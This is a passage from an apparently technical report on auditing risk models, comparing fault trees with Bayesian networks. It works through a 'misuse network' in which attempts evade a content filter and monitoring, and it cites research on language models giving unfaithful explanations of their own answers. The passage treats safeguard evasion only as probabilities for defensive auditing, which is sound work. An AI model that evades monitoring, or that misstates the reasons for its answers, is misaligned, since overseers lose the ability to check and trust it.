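| What the operator knows | Without the extra safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the technique | 4.25 | 3.425 |
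| The technique is new | 35.75 | 6.575 |
| The technique is familiar | 0.75 | 3.075 |

Without more information, the operator's best choice is to apply the safeguard to every attempt, at 3.425. If the operator knew N first, it would apply the safeguard only to new techniques:

0.10 × 6.575 + 0.90 × 0.75 = 1.3325

The difference, 2.0925, is the value of information, the most the operator should pay per attempt to learn whether the technique is new. An imperfect detector is worth less. For example, one that flagged 80 per cent of new techniques and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of familiar ones would be worth 1.30.

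An auditor will more often want to know whether the operator should pay for a better estimate of p, the share of attempts that use new techniques. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, and the operator must treat all attempts alike. The safeguard is worth its cost only if P(B) is above 0.033, which requires p to be above 0.074. A study that showed which value is correct would therefore change the decision only if p were 0.05, and would be worth 0.375 per attempt. If the two possible values were 0.08 and 0.12, the study would be worth nothing for this decision, because the safeguard would be worth its cost at both.

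The value of knowing N also depends on the loss assigned to a successful evasion, and a larger loss can reduce it. If the loss were 1,000 units instead of 100, the operator would apply the safeguard even to familiar techniques, so knowing N would be worth nothing. The loss figure is a judgment that a regulator may reasonably dispute, so the analyst should repeat the calculation with other values.

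Many network studies instead rank variables by how much learning them reduces entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. This is a reasonable guide to prediction, but not to spending. Learning N reduces the uncertainty about B from 0.25 to 0.15 bits. If the safeguard cost 40 units, the operator wouldn't use it even against new techniques, so learning N would be worthless, but it would reduce the uncertainty by the same amount. Learning whether the filter missed an attempt reduces the uncertainty more, by 0.16 bits, but the operator usually can't know that while the attempt is under way.

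*Bayesian Networks in Environmental Risk Assessment* (Kaikkonen, Parviainen and colleagues, 2020) draws the same distinction between the two methods. Of the 72 risk models it reviews, 18 included decisions or the value of outcomes, but only ten included both. The other 62 lacked at least one of the two, and a value-of-information calculation needs both.

### A minimum sensitivity table

An auditor should ask for a table with a line for each doubtful entry, at least one combination of changes, and a test of each disputed arrow. The table for the misuse network could look like this. The ranges are invented, except the one for monitoring and new techniques, which comes from the specimen record.

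| Item | Value (range) | P(T) | Slope | Extra safeguard stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new techniques | 0.10 (0.05–0.20) | 0.030–0.082 | 0.35 | Below 0.074 |
| Unprotected endpoint | 0.005 (0.001–0.05) | 0.043–0.090 | 0.96 | Never |
| Filter misses, new technique | 0.55 (0.40–0.70) | 0.038–0.057 | 0.065 | Below 0.41 |
| Monitoring misses, new technique | 0.65 (0.50–0.80) | 0.039–0.055 | 0.055 | Below 0.48 |
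| Filter misses, familiar technique | 0.05 (0.03–0.08) | 0.045–0.051 | 0.13 | Never |
| Monitoring misses, familiar technique | 0.15 (0.10–0.20) | 0.045–0.050 | 0.045 | Never |
| Share of new techniques and both miss rates on them, all at their upper limits | – | 0.122 | – | Still pays |
| Arrow from N to M removed | – | 0.025 | – | Yes |
| Arrow from C to M added | – | 0.025–0.105 | – | If the misses overlap little |

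The endpoint has the steepest slope but doesn't affect the decision about the extra safeguard, because the safeguard doesn't cover that route. Only the share of new techniques and the filter's miss rate on them can reverse the decision within their ranges, so further evidence on these two should be funded first. The last column resembles the "admissible deviation" in *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds* (2012), the amount an entry can change before a different state of a variable becomes the most likely.

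The analyst will probably need more than one program. GeNIe calculates the sensitivity functions and their slopes. SamIam, which Chan and Darwiche used, finds the change to one entry or a whole table that would produce a given result, and lets the user lock entries such as logical zeros. *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* (2023) describes bnmonitor as the first comprehensive software for checking a network, and the checking functions in other software as minimal. For large networks, the method in *The YODO algorithm* (2023) calculates the slopes for all entries efficiently. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli use it to choose which entries to include in their global analysis. To test added or removed arrows, the analyst has to build the altered networks herself, but any Bayesian network program can then calculate the results.

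## Explaining a network's results to human reviewers

A sensitivity table can show a reviewer which numbers matter most, but she may still not understand why the misuse network gives a new technique a probability of 0.84 once both safeguards have missed an attempt. Aviation users of the Dutch model raised the same concern when they asked that it not be a black box.

Lacave and Díez (2002), in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, distinguish three things a reviewer may want explained:

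- the model, meaning its variables, arrows and tables ("new techniques make both safeguards more likely to miss");
- the reasoning that leads from the observations to a result (why two misses raise the probability of a new technique from 0.10 to 0.84);
- the evidence, meaning the unobserved conditions that best account for what happened (what probably lay behind a successful attempt).

Software can explain the model fairly well. Elvira, a program from a group of Spanish universities, colours each arrow according to whether the parent raises or lowers the child variable. It treats the direction as known only if the effect is the same for every combination of the other parents' values. Elvira makes the row-by-row comparisons needed to check this, which are impractical by hand in a large table. Lacave and Díez mention its use in debugging HEPAR-II, a medical network.

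Some consider a Bayesian network's reasoning harder to explain than that of programs designed to imitate human reasoning, because the network follows the rules of probability.

### Evidence that flows both ways

Fault-tree calculations usually run only upwards, but in a network an observation can also change probabilities against the arrows. The probability that an attempt uses a new technique (N) depends on what else the reviewer knows about the attempt:

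| What the reviewer knows | Probability of a new technique |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| Monitoring missed it | 0.325 |
| The filter missed it | 0.55 |
| Both missed it | 0.84 |
| It succeeded | 0.76 |
| It succeeded, through an unprotected endpoint | 0.10 |

The last two rows are an example of explaining away. Most successful attempts get past both safeguards, and most of those use new techniques, so a success makes a new technique likely. But if the attempt came through an unprotected endpoint, the endpoint is enough to explain the success, and the probability of a new technique drops back to 0.10. No arrow connects the endpoint to the technique, and the two are independent until the success is known. A reviewer who reads independence from the arrows needs to remember that observing a common effect can remove it.

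Most people struggle to adjust probabilities correctly when one cause explains away another, and to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Individuals vs. BARD* that psychologists on their team confirmed this in experiments. Reviewers of fault trees seldom face these problems, because they rarely reason back from the top event.

### A worked explanation

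For the case in which both safeguards missed, a short calculation can replace the network's output. A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the technique is new, divided by its probability if the technique is familiar:

Filter missed: 0.55 / 0.05 = 11

Monitoring missed: 0.65 / 0.15 ≈ 4.33

Before any observation, the odds of a new technique are 0.10 to 0.90, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by both ratios gives the new odds:

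(1 / 9) × 11 × 4.33 ≈ 5.3

P(N given both missed) = 5.3 / 6.3 ≈ 0.84

New techniques are rare, but the filter misses them 11 times as often as familiar ones, and monitoring misses them more than four times as often. When both miss, a new technique is therefore about five times as likely as a familiar one. Every number comes from the tables, so a reviewer who doubts the conclusion knows which entries to question.

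The multiplication is valid only if the two misses are independent once the reviewer knows whether the technique is new. The misuse network assumes this, though expert E would dispute it. In the extreme case, monitoring misses everything that the filter misses. The second miss then adds no information, its ratio is 1, and the probability of a new technique is only 0.55. In general, the analyst has to calculate the second ratio among the attempts that the filter missed:

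P(M given N and C) / P(M given not N, and C)

A more common mistake is to count an event and its consequence as independent evidence. A successful attempt has a likelihood ratio of about 29 in favor of a new technique. An analyst who multiplied this by the filter's likelihood ratio of 11 would get a probability of 0.97 for a new technique. The correct probability is 0.84, because an attempt usually succeeds only if the filter has missed it.

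Some explanations use differences in probability instead of ratios, and these differences depend on the order of the observations. The filter's miss adds 0.45 to the probability of a new technique if the reviewer learns of it first, and 0.52 if she already knows that monitoring missed the attempt. Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues avoid this problem in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (2025) by measuring what each observation contributes given all the others. In the example, the filter's miss contributes 0.52 and monitoring's miss contributes 0.29. These add up to more than the total rise of 0.74, so a report should warn readers not to sum them.

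### Methods for larger networks

Researchers have proposed many ways to generate explanations automatically, but they have not settled on what a good explanation looks like. Tesic and Hahn studied that question in *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks*, a case study of the explanations people write.

The most probable explanation is the most likely combination of states for all the unobserved variables. For a successful attempt, it is that the technique was new, both safeguards missed it and the endpoint was protected, with a probability of 0.75. The second most likely combination, at 0.14, differs only in that the technique was familiar. This answer is compact, but it can leave out a possible cause. An unprotected endpoint has a total probability of 0.11, spread over eight combinations, and the most likely of these has only 0.08. In a network with 150 variables,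 even the most likely combination may have a very low probability, and it includes many variables that the reviewer doesn't care about. *Evaluating Computational Models of Explanation Using Human Judgments* reports two experiments in which two other methods matched people's own choices and ratings of explanations better than the most probable explanation did.

Factor arguments follow the paths along which evidence affects a result. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that lists the paths from each observation to the target variable and calculates the effect of each. It then compares the combined effect of several paths with the product of their separate effects. If the two are close, the program presents the paths separately, strongest first. Otherwise it presents them as one argument.

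One example of a joint argument is an AND gate with two inputs, each independently true with a probability of one half. The output is true with a probability of one quarter, so its odds are 1 to 3. Learning that one input is true triples the odds. Treating the two inputs as separate reasons would triple the odds twice, giving 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. But the output is certain when both inputs are true, so an explanation that listed them separately would understate their combined effect.

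The program uses a template to turn each step into a sentence, including a word for the step's strength. A change of more than 1 in the logarithm of the odds is described as "strongly", more than 0.5 as "moderately" and more than 0.1 as "weakly". With natural logarithms, the filter's miss (2.40) and monitoring's miss (1.47) both count as "strongly", though the first changes the odds by a factor of 11 and the second by a factor of 4.33. The scale is also awkward for rare accidents. A rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 would count as "strongly" too, but according to research cited by Lacave and Díez, people's choice of words depends more on the difference between two probabilities than on their ratio. It is safest to print the numbers beside the words.

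Sevilla and colleagues checked how well the arguments reproduced the results of a standard algorithm on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables. The rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of at least 0.92, but the probabilities implied by the arguments were off by 0.07 to 0.14 on average. The arguments also tended to overstate the effect of the evidence. An auditor can therefore use such text to see which paths matter, but not to recover the result. The calculation slows quickly as networks grow, and the researchers recommend it for networks of around 20 variables.

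Researchers have applied both support graphs and scenarios to legal evidence. A support graph takes the part of the network that connects the observations to a conclusion and redraws it as steps in an argument. For the conclusion "the technique was new", the graph would have one branch from the filter's miss and another from the miss by monitoring. Sevilla and colleagues object that a support graph gives a single argument that does not separate the contribution of each piece of evidence.

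A scenario is a story, built from a fragment of the network, that accounts for the evidence. Three main scenarios could explain a successful attempt: an attacker with a new technique evaded both safeguards (probability 0.76), an attacker with a familiar technique evaded both (0.14), or the attempt came through an unprotected endpoint (0.11). The probabilities add up to slightly more than 1 because an attempt can fit two scenarios. An incident investigator may find scenarios easier to use than a list of likelihood ratios, but a vivid story can seem more probable than it is, so each scenario needs its probability next to it.

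### Explanations written by language models

All these methods fill in templates, which produce stiff text and adapt poorly to large networks. Nyberg and colleagues call language models a natural next step, but warn that someone has to validate the output to make sure it doesn't misrepresent the network's inferences.

One risk is that the language model does the calculation itself and gets it wrong. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared language models' probabilities with exact Bayesian answers as evidence accumulated. Without reasoning, the models diverged substantially from the exact answers after a few observations. In a protein identification task, recent models often picked the likeliest candidate but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning switched on, modern models came close to the exact answers in a guessing game, however many observations they had.

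The other risk is that the explanation gives the wrong reasons for a correct answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this in language models. They used a second language model to change one concept in a question at a time, estimated how much each change affected the answer, and compared the influential concepts with those the explanation implied were influential. They found recognisable patterns of mismatch. The models were explaining their own answers, so the study doesn't measure how well language models describe a Bayesian network.

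For a network, a similar test is simpler because any program can recalculate the result exactly. Suppose a language model writes that monitoring's miss was the main reason for the 0.84. Removing that observation lowers the probability to 0.55, but removing the filter's miss lowers it to 0.325, so the filter's miss had the larger effect and the sentence is wrong. An operator could take every number from the network program, use the language model only to write the sentences, and then check each stated figure, direction and ranking by recalculating. A text that passes matches the network, though it will repeat any error in the network's tables.

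### Experiments on networks

Most evaluations ask people whether an explanation helped, which is easier than testing whether they understood it. Sevilla and colleagues used a small textbook network about lung disease. They showed three kinds of explanation to 25 people who worked in computer science and engineering, and kept the answers of 21. One kind, factor arguments, scored 4.1 out of 5 for helping people understand, compared with 3.2 for both a plain statement of the change in probability and a rival method. Participants preferred factor arguments in 27 of 41 comparisons.

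*Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) reports a study that recruited 124 members of the public and kept 88 after excluding people who rushed or did badly on a quiz. Participants saw a prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one. Most said that the explanation helped and increased their trust. The study had no comparison group and no deliberately wrong explanation, so it can't show whether that trust was deserved. The written comments are more useful to an auditor, because some participants asked where the initial probabilities came from and several noticed that words such as "weakly" did not fit the changes shown in the diagram.

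Nyberg and colleagues tested how well people understood two small networks. They randomly assigned 124 British crowd workers to see the networks with text, with coloured and animated diagrams, with both, or with neither. On questions about two causes of the same effect, the odds of a correct answer were 2.7 times as high with the diagrams as with neither, 3.9 times with text and 5.2 times with both. According to the team's survey of earlier work, only *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods* had previously measured both what people understood and what they thought of the explanations.

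However, the explanations contained the answers to these questions, so the experiment partly tested whether people could find them. When participants had to combine the explanation with an inference of their own, no version of the explanation detectably helped. A reviewer looking for a flaw has to make such inferences all the time. She would also want to inspect the probability tables, which the participants could not do.

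The BARD project, funded by the US intelligence services' research agency to improve analysts' reasoning, studied people who built networks themselves. Korb and colleagues assigned 256 people either to teams using BARD, which combines network software with structured group discussion, or to work alone with ordinary office software. The 25 teams and 58 individuals wrote reports on three problems over five weeks. One problem involved explaining away and another dependent evidence. The teams earned 41 per cent of the available points and the individuals 17 per cent. Depending on the problem, the teams' advantage was 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores.

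In the team study, about half the participants in each group dropped out, and the design can't separate the benefit of the network from that of teamwork. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants worked alone. The network software was used by 29 people, while 30 others had only general advice on probability. The network users got 48 per cent of the points for the explicit questions, against 20 per cent for the others, but they had also had 3.5 hours of training, compared with 1.5 hours for the others.

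Both experiments are good evidence that people with little training can use a network to avoid common errors of reasoning. They are much weaker evidence about review, because the problems supplied the probabilities and nobody had to find a mistake in someone else's model. BARD also generated text explanations of its networks, but Korb and colleagues did not measure the explanations' contribution and thought it was limited.

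### Experiments on trees and attack diagrams

The evidence on how well people read trees comes mostly from computer security. Attack trees break an attacker's goal into steps joined by AND and OR gates, and attack–defence trees add countermeasures. In their survey, Lallie, Debattista and Bal group fault trees with these notations as visual aids for understanding attacks.

In *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (2025), 38 bachelor's students with limited technical background each used attack–defence trees, attack graphs and CORAS diagrams (another notation for threats) on different scenarios. They found attack–defence trees and CORAS broadly acceptable, but acceptability, like the ratings in the network studies, reflects perception.

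Gerritse (2026), in a bachelor's thesis, showed 36 people the same attacks as a tree and as a graph. The participants more often found the tree clearer for identifying the attacker's main goal and where countermeasures act. In a more complex scenario, the graph helped them list the possible attack paths more completely. Bearfield and Marsh similarly observed that an event tree and a network made different things easy to see.

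None of these experiments included professional regulators or showed the same readers one system as both a fault tree and a Bayesian network. The participants closest to regulators were the engineers and computer scientists in the study by Sevilla and colleagues, and 16 medical experts in an earlier evaluation that Babakov and colleagues mention. To test the safety engineers' view directly, researchers could give experienced reviewers the misuse model in either notation, with the same errors planted in both, and count how many they find. The errors could include an OR where an AND belongs or a missing common cause.

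## Validating an expert-built network when outcomes are rare

A well-documented, clearly explained network can still give the wrong probability. Checking the probability of a rare event by counting how often it happens takes more trials than anyone can run.

### How many trials it takes

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound after n event-free trials is the value of p that makes this 0.05:

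(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications. After 100 operations without a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3 per cent.

Supporting a claim that an event's probability is at most one in a million takes about three million trials without the event. A single event in those trials would raise the upper bound to 1.6 in a million. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. By the same rule, supporting that rate would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying by one aircraft.

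An operator with 10,000 event-free trials can show only that the probability of the event is below about 0.0003 per trial, at 95% confidence. If its model gives one in a million, the remaining factor of 300 comes from the model's structure and from judgment, and the reviewer has to find out which assumptions and judgments produce it.

In both fault trees and networks, analysts who use these bounds as inputs can instead overstate the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of them compounds the pessimism. For ten components under an OR gate, each tested 1,000 times without a failure, adding the ten bounds of 0.003 gives 0.03. If the analyst instead gives each failure rate a probability distribution, starting from a flat prior, the 95 per cent limit for the total is about 0.016.

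The bounds can also distort a choice between safeguards. A new safeguard with no misses in 100 tests has an upper bound of 0.03 on its miss rate. This looks worse than an old safeguard's observed miss rate of 0.005, from 50 misses in 10,000 tests, although nothing in the tests suggests that the new one is worse. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, therefore recommend using a prior based on all the available information and carrying the whole distribution through later calculations.

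Many events inside a network are not rare, though. The probability of B, the event that an attempt gets past both safeguards, is 0.02 in the original misuse tree and 0.0425 in the network with the common cause. Out of 1,000 test attempts, about 20 would get past both safeguards if the tree were right, and about 42 if the network were. An operator who chose the network when the count was 30 or more, and the tree otherwise, would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time, whichever model was correct. The test attempts would need to include the same proportion of new techniques as real attempts.

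The test would reveal little about rarer outcomes. If one successful attempt in 20,000 led to serious harm, the network would put that harm at about 2.4 per million attempts, but the test would provide no evidence about the one-in-20,000 rate.

### Seven kinds of validity

When modellers have no data, they usually ask the experts whether they agree with the finished network. Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, wanted a more demanding check for a network that models how long arriving passengers take to get through Australian airports. They borrowed seven kinds of validity from psychometrics, the measurement of things that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence. They treat no single test as decisive and combine the evidence from several.

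| Kind | Question | A test on the misuse network | What passing does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the network fit what is known in its field? | Look for its main ideas in research on fraud and filter evasion | That the research covers new techniques |
| Face | Does it look right to people who know the system? | Show the arrows, states and tables to experts who did not build it | That beliefs shared by all the experts are true |
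| Content | Does it have all the relevant factors and states, and no others? | Compare it with incident reports and published lists of attack methods | That there are no causes nobody has recorded |
| Concurrent | Does a part of it behave like the matching part of another network? | Compare the monitoring part with a bank's fraud network, ideally one built from data | That the parts fit together correctly |
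| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? | Compare the whole network with one for payment fraud | That the two models do not share a mistake |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of other systems? | Ask experts to pick the real network from altered copies | That the one they recognise is accurate |
| Predictive | Does it behave like the real system? | Compare its predictions with test results | That its probabilities for rarer events are right |

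Pitchforth and Mengersen apply these questions separately to a network's structure, states and table entries, and only then to its overall behaviour. The order matters because errors can cancel out. Suppose new techniques made up 5 per cent of attempts instead of 10, but got past both safeguards 71 per cent of the time instead of 36. P(B) would still be 0.0425, so testing B alone would reveal neither error.

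Checking content validity involves a different test at each of the three levels. For the structure, a reviewer might read incident reports and find that attackers' skill comes up repeatedly but is missing from the diagram. For the states, she checks that they cover every possibility. Pitchforth and Mengersen describe a variable with the states "above twelve people" and "below twelve people", which leaves out exactly twelve. In the misuse network, "alert within 24 hours" and "alert after 24 hours" would leave out attempts that never raise an alert. For the table entries, she compares the experts' 0.65 with published miss rates for similar monitoring, and the modellers have to justify any large difference.

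Face validity is the easiest kind of validity to test and, according to Pitchforth and Mengersen, the weakest. Experts who judge numbers they supplied themselves will rarely disagree with them, a problem known as criterion contamination. The remedy is to have one group of experts build the network and another check it. Where experts are scarce, the modellers can ask each one to assess the answers as a rival would.

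Other parts of the framework are weaker. As an example of discriminant validity, Pitchforth and Mengersen say that the airport network should look different from a model of students' progress through school, but almost any airport network would pass that test. Their other test of discriminant validity, a form of Turing test, is harder to pass. The reviewer might swap the two rows of a table in one copy of the misuse network and remove an arrow in another, then ask outside experts to find the original. If the experts can't, the altered details don't reflect any knowledge they share.

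They also say that modellers without data can test predictive validity against a hypothetical model built from case studies or formal walkthroughs. This is a useful check on consistency, but it hardly tests prediction because it compares one set of judgments with another.

### Tests a reviewer can run

In *Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks*, Mahoney and Laskey (1996) advise evaluators to look for problems on which a network fails rather than demonstrate that it works. The easiest way is to run the network under extreme conditions, where the right answer is obvious. If no passengers arrive at the airport, the network should assign probability 1 to processing none. If the misuse filter never missed anything, P(T) should fall to 0.005, the risk from the unprotected endpoint alone. If someone had filled in the table for B as an OR gate, the result would be 0.204, and the reviewer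 would know something was wrong before opening the table. But these runs don't test the ordinary values. With a perfect filter, P(T) would be the same if monitoring's miss rate for new techniques were 0.30 instead of 0.65.

To replay past cases, the reviewer enters what people knew at the time and compares the network's output with what happened. In the misuse network, 76 per cent of successful attempts use a new technique, so about 23 of 30 confirmed successes should have used one. If only 12 did, the network might be wrong, or the operator might be discovering mainly the successes that use familiar techniques. The reviewer cannot tell which from the cases alone. The reviewer also has to check that the modellers did not use the same cases to build the network.

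A second team can build its own model from the same question and evidence without seeing the first model. Where the two models differ, the reviewer learns which judgments matter. Agreement is weaker evidence because both teams may have taken their miss rates from the same 40 simulated attempts.

Checking predictions about intermediate variables is the most useful of these tests for the misuse network, because it can also test an arrow. The network implies that monitoring misses 65 per cent of new techniques, whether or not the filter caught them. Among 1,000 attempts, about 100 would use new techniques, and the filter would miss 55 and catch 45. If expert E is right that skilled attackers evade both safeguards, monitoring might miss 80 per cent of the 55 and only 47 per cent of the 45. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but a gap between 70 and 59 per cent easily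 could, and the operator would need several times as many attempts to detect it.

The operator can also score the experts by asking them to predict the results of such a test beforehand. These questions are closer to the network's contents than the general calibration questions in Cooke's method. If monitoring missed 62 of the 100 new techniques, the result would fall inside four of the five experts' ranges in the specimen record and just below E's, which starts at 0.65. One question is far too few to judge an expert, so the operator would need a dozen or more. Even then, experts who predict common events well may predict rare ones poorly.

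### Results from published networks

Pitchforth, Wu and Mengersen (2014), in *Applying a validation framework to a working airport terminal model*, again used the framework on an airport model. A medical application shows more clearly what the different tests detect. Hill, Joyner and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support*, built a network of 38 variables to recognise rare and serious causes of back pain, such as cancer and spinal infection. They recruited 16 experts, but only seven remained by the second workshop. They could test only four of the seven kinds of validity, because the other three required a comparable network and they found none.

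Five spinal specialists who had taken no part in the elicitation reviewed the structure. The researchers then ran the network on cases from publications and clinical practice, and on variations of those cases, such as one with an added symptom. They measured its predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random case with the condition above a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

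| Condition | Agreement with outside specialists (1 = complete) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer or other growth | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Cauda equina syndrome (compressed nerves at the base of the spine) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Inflammatory condition | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Fracture | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Infection | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Nerve root condition | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The specialists caught the problem with fractures, which the original experts had linked to signs such as bladder trouble and not to severe pain, but they missed the problem with infection. That part of the network predicted little better than chance, yet an auditor who relied on expert review alone would have passed it, because it agreed with the literature and satisfied the specialists. Hill and colleagues suggest that infection is hard to recognise because its symptoms resemble those of other conditions and its risk factors are rare.

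The good scores also call for some caution. The perfect result for inflammatory conditions is based on very few cases. Most of the published cases came from the same consensus paper that the researchers used to check the network's content, so the two tests were not independent. AUC also measures only ranking. If every probability in the network were ten times too low, the AUC would not change, but a regulator comparing the risk with a limit would be badly misled.

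Other modellers have applied the framework more lightly. In *What is an expert?*, a study of expertise among taxonomists, the researchers showed the network's structure to the experts supplying its weights and, when nobody raised concerns, counted five kinds of validity as assessed. The research team and its industry partners checked the electricity-demand network in *Systems Modelling of the Socio-Technical Aspects of Residential Electricity Use*.

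Some modellers ask outside experts to review their network. *Human reliability assessment of intelligent coal mine hoist system* used four new experts because the original four were unlikely to disagree with each other, and the new experts largely endorsed the network. *Assessing the impact of AI-enabled BIM digital twins on construction risks* used five outside construction experts, who found the arrows and main tables plausible. The ranking of the main factors held when the researchers added and removed a few weakly supported arrows. The researchers also checked that their statistical model reproduced the original experts' answers. This tests whether the model represents those experts' opinions, but the opinions could still be wrong about buildings.

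### How often modellers validate their networks

Kaikkonen and colleagues found that a high proportion of the 72 environmental risk models they reviewed had no validation. Modellers who did validate a network most often compared it with existing models. Sensitivity analysis was the next most common method, but most modellers who used it did so to find the main causes of a risk rather than to check the model. Many modellers relied on experts to build the network but reported no check on the logic of its results.

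The record in medicine is little better, although outcomes there are easier to observe. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare*, examined 123 papers from 2012 to 2018. Many reported acceptable accuracy, but only 5 per cent showed that the network also worked on data not used to build it. The reviewers judged 34 per cent of the networks credible, meaning that their logic was clear and they seemed to describe what they were meant to, and two thirds of these drew on expert knowledge. The probability tables were missing from 73 per cent of the papers, so outsiders could not have tested those networks themselves. Kyrimi and colleagues found no network in clinical use, though they concede that journals may not report adoption.

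Most of those medical networks took their numbers from data, so the 5 per cent does not show how modellers treat expert-built ones. The small sample of Barons and colleagues is more relevant. Experts had helped to build about two thirds of its 15 networks, but almost all the papers either did not use experts to evaluate the result or did not describe that evaluation adequately. Software may be part of the reason. *BARD* (2020), a paper on the group software of that name, observes that the common network programs help users to validate against data but offer no structured way to validate with experts.

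Poor validation also occurs outside Bayesian networks. Hill and colleagues cite a review of prognostic models in obstetrics in which only 8.7 per cent had been validated. To show that network modellers validate their work less often than fault-tree analysts, someone would have to count how many published fault trees have been validated.

### Whether fault trees face a lower bar

The top event of a nuclear fault tree, such as a core melt, is as rare as any event in a risk network, and too rare to test the tree's estimate of its probability. Peer reviewers check the tree's logic, data and documents instead. Engineers who accept this for fault trees but require evidence that networks predict outcomes usually justify the difference by citing component data. A hundred pumps tested monthly provide 1,200 trials a year, so two and a half years without a failure would support a failure probability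 of 0.001 per start. Few modellers have comparable data for a network variable such as "competence of the drilling engineer".

This is a good reason to trust the pump's number, but a weaker reason to trust the top event's probability. If three such pumps back each other up, a tree that treats them as independent gives a probability of 10⁻⁹ that all three fail. No test has come near that figure, and the reduction from 0.001 for one pump to 10⁻⁹ for all three comes almost entirely from assuming independence. The successful component predictions in WASH-1400 had the same limitation.

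Component data are also scarce for human error, common causes and software, which is where networks are most often proposed. The airliner requirement of 10⁻⁹ that Littlewood and Strigini cite excludes software faults. They wrote that developers of software in the most critical roles do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its numerical target. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. A fault tree with a basic event called "software fails" needs a judgment of that event's probability, just as a network does.

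Component data therefore explain most of the difference for pumps, valves and relays, but very little of it elsewhere. Whether such data exist depends on the system, not on whether it is modelled as a fault tree or a Bayesian network. A network converted from a pump fault tree uses the same data as the tree, and a misuse tree redrawn to include new techniques needs the same expert judgments as the network.

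## File formats, software dependence and independent recalculation

A reviewer who accepts the evidence behind every number in a model still has to check that the reported result follows from those numbers. She can do this by hand for the original misuse tree. For a nuclear PRA or a large Bayesian network, she needs the analyst's files, a program that can read them, and a record of how the analyst ran the model.

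### What the analyst has to hand over

For a Bayesian network, the package should contain:

- the variables and arrows;
- each variable's states, by name and in the order the tables use;
- the tables, with any equation or shortcut (such as noisy-OR) that generated them;
- the evidence entered for each reported result;
- the algorithm and its settings, including the intervals into which the program divides continuous variables;
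- the random seed and the number of samples, if the program estimates probabilities by sampling;
- the program's name and version.

Users can easily forget to clear evidence before saving a Bayesian network. If someone saved the misuse network with the observation "filter missed" still entered, the next user would get 0.428 for the probability of a successful attempt instead of 0.0473.

For a fault tree, the analyst hands over the gates, the basic events with their probabilities and any common-cause groups, along with the cut-off and the approximation used. The model's version matters too, because plant owners revise their models for years. *Enhancement of Industry Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Tools* (Vedros, Boring and colleagues, 2021) suggests keeping a plant's model and its documents in Git, the version-control system programmers use. Nobody could change the main copy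 directly, and each proposed change would need a peer review and a complete rerun. A reviewer could then trace a reported probability to the exact version of the model that produced it.

### Exchange formats for fault trees

Specialists in nuclear risk launched the Open-PSA Initiative in 2007, partly because they could not easily move a model from one program to another. (PSA, probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA.) Their format, set out in *The Open-PSA Model Exchange Format* (Open-PSA Initiative, 2017), covers fault trees, event trees, probability distributions, common-cause groups and the rules analysts use to add recovery actions. Analysts can also use it to record results, along with the model version, calculation engine and cut-offs. The Initiative wanted every correct program to interpret a model identically, but accepted that programs with different calculation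 methods might still give different results.

In *Validation Project for the Open-PSA Model Exchange using RiskSpectrum® and CAFTA®*, Epstein, Reinhart and Rauzy describe a test on a full model of the Brunsbüttel plant in Germany. The makers of RiskSpectrum, a widely used nuclear program, exported the model to the new Open-PSA format and imported it again. This is a weak test, because the importer can reverse an exporter's error and return the original model. The Joint Research Centre at Ispra also checked the format with its own program, which is better evidence, though the paper prints no probabilities from either program. Epstein and colleagues called the results completely successful but said the basic goal was only about 85 per cent achieved, and maintaining the format was among the remaining problems.

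The Open-PSA specification proved difficult to maintain. It dates from October 2017, and interest had waned by 2021, according to Vedros and colleagues. Ansys' *Exchange with 3rd Party FTA Tools*, a manual for the safety program medini analyze, still labels the Open-PSA export experimental. According to the manual, if an imported file gives a basic event's probability as an equation, medini analyze issues a warning and sets the probability to 1. If the content filter's probability in the original misuse tree were given as an equation, this would raise P(T) from 0.0249 to 0.204.

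Aras and Diaconeasa (2025) concluded in *Enhancement Assessment Framework for Probabilistic Risk Assessment Tools* that a general exchange of models between PRA programs was not yet feasible. Converters exist for particular pairs. Aras, Earthperson and colleagues (2025) presented one from the NRC's program to Open-PSA in *Facilitating PRA Model Accessibility*.

### Exchange formats for networks

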